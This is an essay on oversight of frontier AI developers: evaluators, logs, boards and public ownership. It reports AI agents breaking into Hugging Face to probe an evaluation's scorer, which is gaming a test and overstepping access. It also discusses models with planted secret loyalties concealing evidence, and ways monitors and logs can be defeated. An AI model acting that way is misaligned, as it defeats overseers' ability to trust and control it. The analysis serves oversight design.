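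However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and an executive can keep such people out of his private team. Other employees have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but using a model to plan a lobbying campaign is not necessarily illegal, so an engineer who thought it was wrong might have no protected way to say so.

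Whistleblowing also works badly when few people know about a project. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, this chance is over 99 per cent for a hundred people, 46 per cent for twelve and 14 per cent for three. An executive can also lower *p* by choosing staff for their loyalty. If it falls to 1 per cent, the chance for a team of twelve is about 11 per cent.

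Real colleagues do not decide independently. One person's resignation may encourage another to talk, or a whole team may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, as many people at Volkswagen did for years. But AI changes the number of people more than any other part of the formula. When models do the work of nine of the twelve, three people remain who could call the Attorney General.

### Enforcement and federal pressure

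No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's November suit against OpenAI uses nuisance and unfair-practices laws (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These laws may be more flexible than SB 53 because they do not depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. But Bonta could use them only because the Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI.

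SB 53 could also lose force through federal action. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But the order is not an act of Congress, and OpenAI still treated SB 53 as binding law when it asked California to amend it in August 2026. In late September, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

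OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how far a federal law should go. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts their June 2026 proposals. OpenAI's would create an evaluator that could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Even that power would not stop an executive who intended to use a model only inside the company.

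On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for further legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap". The recommendations include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had said in February that third-party audits might return under the next governor.

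## Evaluators and auditors inside the company

California's law does not require developers to let outsiders check their reports about internal models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began to give some outsiders access. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its systems and staff, whereas earlier evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators have come closer than anyone else so far to providing the monitoring that an ownership veto lacks, but the companies have mostly asked them to study the models rather than the people in charge of them.

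### The promises of September

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called for slower AI development, and committed Anthropic to them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators were to get "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Apollo, which has since become one of OpenAI's evaluators, argues for embedding evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Both points apply to an executive with a private model, which he may never release.

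On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The accord is better designed than the September pledges in one respect, because it provides a group of directors, which an evaluator needs in order to report a problem. But it is vague about how much access evaluators should get. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes its wording, under which companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could do that and show the auditor very little.

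### Who got in, and what they may see

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

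Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main limits |
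|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest level) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at Anthropic (highest level) | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams do | No customer data, privileged papers or model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
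| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

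OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge, although it may meet the accord.

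By the end of November, two of the accord's six signatories had brought in evaluators under the new promises. The other four do not seem to have announced anything similar.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had already investigated OpenAI in the summer, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its report of 26 August, which METR calls a "brief independent investigation", covers the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, which made six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

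In six days inside the company, the investigators improved on the public account of the attack, working mainly from messages and files the agents had left behind. They established how many agents took part and how they coordinated. They also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The state attorneys general, who had no such access when they wrote to OpenAI, had described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key.

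Three people could not read all this material themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand the aims of many AI agents working together.

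AI companies have given the evaluator METR free use of their models for its research. If an evaluator used a developer's own model to search for signs of a secret loyalty to the chief executive, a model with that loyalty might not report them. The evaluator should use another company's model, or at least repeat part of the search with one.

METR's report came about six weeks after the attack and fifteen weeks after the agents' first messages to each other. That is quick for an investigation, and much quicker than the ones at Volkswagen or Rolls-Royce. But the investigation started because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and told the public. A regulator whose staff are being studied by an executive's private team would have no similar event to notice. OpenAI also invited the investigators, and an executive with something to hide would be reluctant to do that.

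### Models that obey the wrong person

Current evaluations mostly test for misalignment, not misuse by a developer's leaders. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that somebody would have noticed if it had reasoned about trying. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines the same four claims.

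The chief executive's private model could pass on all four, because it does what he asks and subverts nobody who gives it instructions. At his request, it helps his team of twelve weaken a regulator and influence his directors. An evaluator could spend four months at the company and publish an accurate, favourable report without ever learning what the team was doing.

METR's remit at Anthropic is wider, since it includes the company's practices. Even so, employee-like access is not enough for checking on the company's leaders, because employees cannot normally read what the chief executive asks a model. The closest parallel to the role needed is an auditor who reports to the independent directors and can demand the executives' own records.

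### Records that would expose misuse

The three channels of misuse leave different traces, and leaders could falsify any single record, so an evaluator would want several records that can be checked against each other.

| Record | What it could reveal | How leaders might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of who used which model, when and for what | Use for private advantage | Run a copy of the model that is not connected to the log |
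| Inventory of all models, including versions without safeguards, with the number of users | Hoarding and secret deployment | Leave a model out, or add users who never log in |
| Accounts of computing power, matched to known work | Hidden training, or large hidden use | Hide a small job inside a big one |
| History of changes to training data and instructions | A planted loyalty or bias | Present the change as routine |
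| Confidential interviews | Any of the three | Choose loyal staff and frighten the others |

The log must be hard to alter. The system can compute a short code from each entry and the code before it, and send the newest code to the evaluator every hour. If someone later changes an old entry, the codes will no longer match those the evaluator holds. This method exposes changes to existing entries, but it can't detect use that nobody recorded. Companies' own monitors also have weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for spotting misaligned agents and had found several new weaknesses.

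Accounts of computing power help to reveal activity missing from the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 chips and can explain their use to within 2 per cent. A secret training run on 20,000 chips would leave an obvious gap of 20 per cent. But if a private team ran 50 copies of an existing model day and night, at 16 chips each, it would use only 800 chips, or 0.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error. A short round of extra training to plant a loyalty in a model might be just as hard to see. Such accounts are therefore much more useful for detecting the secret training of a new model than the secret use of an existing one.

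An inventory makes the log easier to search. If one in 10,000 of the company's sessions with its models belongs to the private team, an evaluator who reads 1,000 sessions at random has about a 10 per cent chance of opening one of them. If the inventory shows that a very capable model has twelve users, she can read 20 of their sessions instead. If one in ten of those users' sessions mentions the regulator or the directors, she has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. She would also want to scan the company's storage for model weights herself, since whoever compiled the inventory could have left a model out.

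Of the records an evaluator would need, the history of training changes is the closest to existing practice. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo its records of training interventions, along with selected training data and unreleased models. An evaluator looking for a planted loyalty would need the same material for every important model, plus the approver's name and stated reason for each change.

Staff can explain in interviews what the records mean, but only if they feel free to talk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. OpenAI is stricter with Apollo and selects the employees it may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo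 may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they would prevent any effective investigation of its leaders, because an engineer on the private team could not tell Apollo about misuse without the company finding out. METR's October proposals include private interviews with staff, and a duty to disclose misuse by leaders would depend heavily on such interviews.

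OpenAI's employees also have recent reasons for caution. The company dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses the three of giving sensitive information to people including an outside review group without following the proper procedures, while they maintain that they acted within their duties. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but either way, an employee who knows about an executive's private project will think harder before mentioning it.

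An evaluator's level of access determines what they can do with these records. A reviewer on Anthropic's lowest level sees a chapter of a report the company has already written, so they could not find a private team unless the company had written about it. Even OpenAI's more generous terms would not be enough, since they restrict the evaluator to particular models and periods, and might not include the executive's model. To check for misuse by leaders, an evaluator must at least be able to pick any model on the inventory, any user in the log and any employee, without the leaders being able to narrow that access.

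### Evaluators whom the company picks and pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

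Evaluators have tried different ways of staying independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and it doesn't let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest.

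Some evidence suggests that an evaluator chosen by the company can criticise it bluntly. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample and framing of a survey about model use. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access in October. But criticising a survey is much less dangerous to a chief executive than asking to read his sessions, and METR's access still depends on the company's goodwill.

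A better arrangement would have all the large developers pay into a common fund and an outside party assign the evaluators. An ownership veto could also help if the company needed the holder's consent to dismiss an evaluator or change her contract. The leaders could still obstruct her in small ways, but they could not end the inspection on their own when it came close to exposing misuse.

### Secrets, security and privacy

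Companies have a serious argument for keeping trade secrets out of published assessments. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

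His point is reasonable for research methods but weaker for misuse by leaders. An evaluator could report, without describing how a model works, that twelve people had sole use of it and used it to study the directors. That information would not help a competitor build a similar model. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them, is also valuable because readers at least know where to be suspicious.

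Legal privilege is a more awkward exception. Anthropic withholds privileged information from METR, and Volkswagen could withhold it from its monitor. An executive might put a lawyer in charge of his project on the regulator and call everything it produced legal advice. That claim might well be legally wrong, but the evaluator could not read the documents to show it. An independent lawyer or a judge would have to decide which documents were privileged.

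Letting in more people also creates more chances for espionage and theft, which is a good reason for evaluators to work on company computers in company offices, as METR does at Anthropic. That risk doesn't justify withholding the logs, since evaluators can check who used a model without having a copy of its weights. Withholding the logs also leaves the company's leaders unwatched, which doesn't improve security if they are the suspected risk.

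Employees might object to complete logging more strongly than their bosses. The logs record everyone's questions to a model, and a company could use them to find out who is unhappy or who has been talking to journalists. Evaluators do not need to read everything, so the system could record the user, the model and the time for everyone, but let evaluators open the contents only for restricted models, for senior executives, or where there is a specific reason. The burden would then fall mainly on the people with the most power. Managers should not be able to see which employees the evaluator has interviewed.

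### Who receives the findings

The evaluator's report could also reach the wrong people. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. A president might want the private model for himself, as he might if he held a consent right over it, and a confidential report to the White House would tell him the model exists. If he and the executive were already sharing the model, the report would go to one of the people misusing it.

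No single recipient is safe to rely on, so the evaluator should send the same findings to several at once, such as the company's independent directors, a state attorney general and a legislative committee that includes opposition members. The raw logs could stay at the company. Publication protects best against a secret deal, though an evaluator might have to withhold some technical details, such as those of a hacking tool. Sending findings to more people makes leaks more likely, but a leak about an executive's private team would probably do less harm than a report that one of the executive's allies could suppress.

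### An evaluator cannot stop anything

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but METR, unlike the agencies that employ bank examiners, cannot order the company to change its conduct.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its November report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said it would soon publish its own analysis. But if METR and Anthropic disagree, METR can only argue its case in public, and Anthropic decides what its policy requires.

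Amodei wants more than this, including a government power to block models, which Anthropic proposed in June. But The Decoder reported that he wants mandatory outside tests in four areas, which are hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and these do not include a chief executive's use of an obedient model against his own directors.

Suppose an evaluator with all the access described here finds the private team in its second week. She asks for an explanation, and the executive tells her the work is confidential. She drafts a report, and his lawyers spend two weeks on redactions. Meanwhile, the team keeps working because nobody has told it to stop. To protect the directors, someone outside the executive's control would have to cut off the team's access on the day she raised the alarm, and decide afterwards whether she was right.

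## Directors with a duty to act: Anthropic's trust and the Sanders bill

An evaluator who finds an executive's private team needs somebody else to stop it. A board of directors can do so by dismissing the chief executive or ordering staff to cut off a model. Anthropic lets an outside trust choose most of its directors, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the American public half the stock of every large AI company and seats on its board.

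### The trust's single share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now elect four of seven directors.

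Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on ordinary matters |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of the total on ordinary matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
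| T | The trust, with one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders keep their 50.1 per cent however many new shares Anthropic issues. They decide by majority how to cast it, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three of the other six, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The majority rule protects the company against one founder acting alone, but much less against several acting together.

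The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can choose directors who might. Libnanews adds that the trust appoints directors and gives advice, while the board sets the strategy. The OpenAI Foundation appoints directors too, but it also has a list of consent rights and a safety committee.

### What the trustees would learn

A chief executive who gave twelve employees sole use of an unreleased model would not need the trustees' permission. The trustees would hear about it only if the directors told them, and the directors depend on the executives for most of what they know. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trust reportedly also gets regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of a risk report, and approves the reviewers. These rights help the trust check a model's dangers, but a review would not reveal the arrangement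 unless the risk report covered how executives use the company's models.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance experience may be more useful than AI safety experience against misuse by executives, because boards have long had to deal with managers who use company resources for themselves. But directors without technical staff could not tell whether a log of model use was complete.

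The trust has lost technical expertise before. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted in 2024 that Paul Christiano and another trustee with a background in AI safety had left and nobody had replaced them. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

### How soon the trust could act

If the trust's four directors supported the chief executive's private team, the trustees could, on paper, quickly remove them and elect four others, who could then outvote the rest of the board. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement is private, so it isn't publicly known how many trustees must agree or how much notice they must give.

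Finding new directors could take much longer than removing the old ones. On 7 October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tie. He would probably have had to stand aside from a vote on his own dismissal, but a vote on who may use an unreleased model might not have counted as a vote about him. The trust could fill seats faster by keeping a list of people ready to join the board at short notice.

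Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, and that the employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Some kind of override is reasonable because the trustees choose their own successors and could go badly wrong. But if the trust acted against a founder, he and his fellow founders would be one of the two groups whose agreement is needed to overrule it. The other group would be the staff, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Anthropic could suspend the override while the trust was investigating a founder.

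The founders' share will eventually lapse. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard reports that the directors will then sit in three groups with three-year terms. This arrangement makes a hostile takeover harder but can also keep bad directors in place, so the trust's right to remove its directors early would become more important.

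For now, Anthropic's need for money gives nobody much leverage over it. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public offering and a private sale of shares raised another $107.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Together these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion it has promised to pay for computing and other commitments within 12 months. A holder with a veto over new shares could have asked for a great deal in November, but might now have to wait years for another chance.

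The prospectus gives the trust "the authority to elect and remove" directors, but the trust doesn't have to use it. A duty to act would need a trigger and a deadline. For example, if an evaluator reported that executives had sole use of an unreleased model, the trustees could have two days to get the board to suspend that use. If the board refused, the trustees would have to replace the directors who voted against the suspension.

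### Half the stock and half the board

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would be compulsory, unlike the voluntary 5 per cent stakes that some have suggested. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill did not yet have a number when it was introduced. Congress does not seem to have acted on it since.

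A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the commission would include representatives of labour, AI safety and privacy, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). The commission would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public and push for ones that help it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that the government would also have "an equal representation on each company's board".

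The Sanders bill would give public directors half the seats on a board, whereas the government appoints only one director at U.S. Steel. But half the seats are enough only to block a proposal, not to pass one. If the public directors proposed to cut off the chief executive's private team and all the company's directors voted against them, the vote would be tied and the team would continue its work. To win, the public directors would need the support of one company director, or a casting vote.

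Even with half of Anthropic's Class A shares, the fund would have only about 25 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, because the founders' share would keep its 50.1 per cent. An equal number of public directors would require adding board seats or taking some away from the trust. The law would have to override Anthropic's charter on both points.

Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Like California's revenue test, this threshold could miss a company that kept its best models for itself, the kind of company where public directors would be most useful.

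The fund would also give the public a reason to tolerate misuse. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A commissioner who halted a company's best model might lower that payment. Lower Saxony had a similar conflict as a shareholder in Volkswagen.

Public directors therefore need a clear legal duty to put the public's interest above profit, whether the profit goes to private investors or to the fund. Otherwise, shareholders might sue a director who halted a profitable model. Legal immunity would protect that director, but if it were too broad, it would also protect a director who knew about the private team and did nothing. A narrower immunity could cover only decisions made in good faith and recorded in writing, and leave a director liable for ignoring a report of misuse.

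### A precedent from the defence industry

The United States already requires government-approved outsiders on the boards of some companies whose owners it does not fully trust. A foreign-owned company that wants to do classified work must usually accept restrictions under the National Industrial Security Program, the federal rules for contractors that handle secrets.

Under one common arrangement, a special security agreement, the foreign owner may have representatives on the board, but outside directors approved by the government must outnumber them. The outside directors also sit on a permanent Government Security Committee with managers who hold security clearances. The company monitors its communications with the foreign parent, reports on its compliance every year, and reviews the report with officials. U.S. Steel's Government Security Committee has a similar role.

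A stricter arrangement, the proxy agreement, is especially relevant to golden shares. American proxy holders vote the foreign owner's shares, but the owner can keep a right of approval over a few matters, such as selling, merging or dissolving the business or mortgaging its assets. These rights are close to a typical list of consent rights. The government lets a foreign owner keep them even though it does not trust the owner with the company's secrets, presumably because they give the owner so little influence over the company's daily work.

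An AI developer would need a different version of these rules, because they would have to guard against its own managers. Executives could not sit on the security committee. The company would have to monitor what executives asked its unreleased models, instead of communications with a foreign parent company. An annual review would be too slow to stop a project that might last six weeks, so the committee would need to see the logs continuously.

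These rules work partly because a contractor that breaks them can lose its clearance and its classified contracts. That threat is much weaker for a company with other customers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An AI developer's directors would therefore need the backing of a law that applied whether or not the company wanted government work.

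### Why hoarding needs a duty to share

A veto is particularly weak against hoarding because hoarding consists mostly of not doing things. A company that keeps its best model to itself does not release it, license it or show it to anyone, and a veto cannot force it to.

Disclosure helps more. If a company announced that twelve of its employees had a model six months ahead of any other, a regulator could be more careful in dealing with them, competitors might work harder to catch up, and voters might object. But the announcement alone would not end the twelve employees' lead.

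A duty to share access could reduce the lead. The developer might have to let several independent bodies use any new model within 30 days of its own staff starting to use it for regular work. These could include a research office of the legislature, a group of state attorneys general and a court-appointed expert. If task length doubles every four months, cutting the lead from six months to one would reduce the private team's advantage in task length from 2.8 times to 1.2 times. The legislature's researchers could use the model to examine the developer's arguments to legislators and look for weaknesses that the developer's own team might exploit.

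The terms of access would matter as much as the date. An executive might use a version that refuses nothing while the legislature's researchers get one that declines most political questions. The amount of access matters too, because a private team that runs 50 copies of a model day and night gets 1,200 hours of work from it each day, while a researcher with one login might get eight. The duty should therefore require giving the researchers the same version of the model and a reasonable amount of computing power.

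A stricter rule would limit the developer's lead. It could forbid the developer to use a model for anything except safety tests if the model was too far ahead of the best one the independent bodies could use. The developer would then have to share the model or wait. Measuring the lead against models on public sale would be a mistake, because the developer could comply by releasing a dangerous model. Measuring it against competitors' models would punish a company for having better researchers and let its rivals hold it back by moving slowly.

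However, sharing also adds risk, because every additional user is another possible source of theft or misuse. Suppose each body independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of letting a dangerous ability reach the wrong people. The chance of at least one such failure is then about 10 per cent a year with five bodies and about 33 per cent with twenty. These percentages are only illustrative, but unauthorised people did reportedly get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

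The developer can lower this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the independent bodies use the model there. It can also separate the model's abilities and give each body only those it needs. To understand how an executive might influence it, a legislature needs the model's skill at planning and persuasion, but not its knowledge of viruses. Hacking is harder to separate, because an executive might use it against the bodies that check him. A few defensive agencies could have that ability, as long as at least one did not answer to the president.

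Some abilities may be too dangerous to share even with these agencies. In that case, the developer should not give its chief executive or his private team sole use of them either. Staff who need them for safety research could be required to have two people from different teams approve each use. If the company claimed that even its own auditors could not safely see the model, it would be hard to justify letting twelve people who report only to the chief executive use it unsupervised.

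### Handing the same power to the government

The most serious objection to public directors is that they could hand a company's advantage in AI to the government. A president controls the army, the prosecutors and the tax authorities, while private companies control the strongest AI models. If the president's allies sat on those companies' boards, he might control both. These directors could see which models were being kept back, demand access for the White House, and replace an executive who refused.

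The president's allies would not need a majority on the board. If half the directors could block his next budget, a chief executive might offer the president a private version of the model to keep them friendly. It would also be easier to build a secret loyalty into the model, because the officials who should investigate the executive ordering it would protect him. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups treats both heads of state and company executives as possible plotters.

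In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove restrictions on military uses of Claude or lose its contract. A company without government directors can refuse such a demand and lose the contract. If half of Anthropic's directors had owed their seats to the president, Hegseth might have got the restrictions removed without a public ultimatum.

A government's stake in a company can be very small. Chinese authorities take stakes in internet and media companies, usually of about 1 per cent, often called special management shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. China's government has many other ways to pressure companies, so the share is probably not the main source of its influence. But it gives the state a place inside the company, and a change of government can change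 the stated purpose of that place.

Sanders's bill has some protection against this. The president could choose only from a list supplied by Congress, and at least three of the seven commissioners would come from outside the largest party on the commission. But the other four could all belong to that party, and they would be a majority. A party that controlled both Congress and the White House could also look for sympathetic people to fill the remaining seats. Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so a commissioner who defied the president might lose her job.

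Dividing the appointments more widely would be safer. The majority leaders in Congress, the minority leaders, the state attorneys general, a panel of judges and a private trust could each choose one of five public directors. A president would then have to win over three directors who did not owe him their seats. Anthropic's trust already avoids the president, but voters have no say over its trustees, who choose their own successors. Directors chosen by public officials and directors chosen by a trust could watch each other as well as the executives.

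It would also help to give public directors only the powers they need, which are to see the logs, suspend a use of a model and report what they find. They would not be able to use the model themselves or tell staff what to ask it, which would remove the easiest way for the government to exploit the company's models. A corrupt director could still threaten to suspend a use of a model unless the company did the president a favour.

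Such threats would be riskier if the company had to publish every instruction from a public director within 30 days, with a judge deciding whether any part must stay secret. Opposition politicians would then see whether the directors kept interfering just before elections.

Courts offer slower protection. A company or an employee could ask a judge to cancel an order that served the governing party. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but an ordinary lawsuit would take far longer. Musk's case against OpenAI took about two years, and in that time an executive or a president could use the disputed model to win an election.

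Keeping the government off the board would not stop it from making demands about the models, since Hegseth made his without having any directors at Anthropic. A president can also approach a chief executive privately, and both may want to keep their arrangement secret. Directors chosen by the opposition or the states would have a reason to expose it, if they could see who was using the model.
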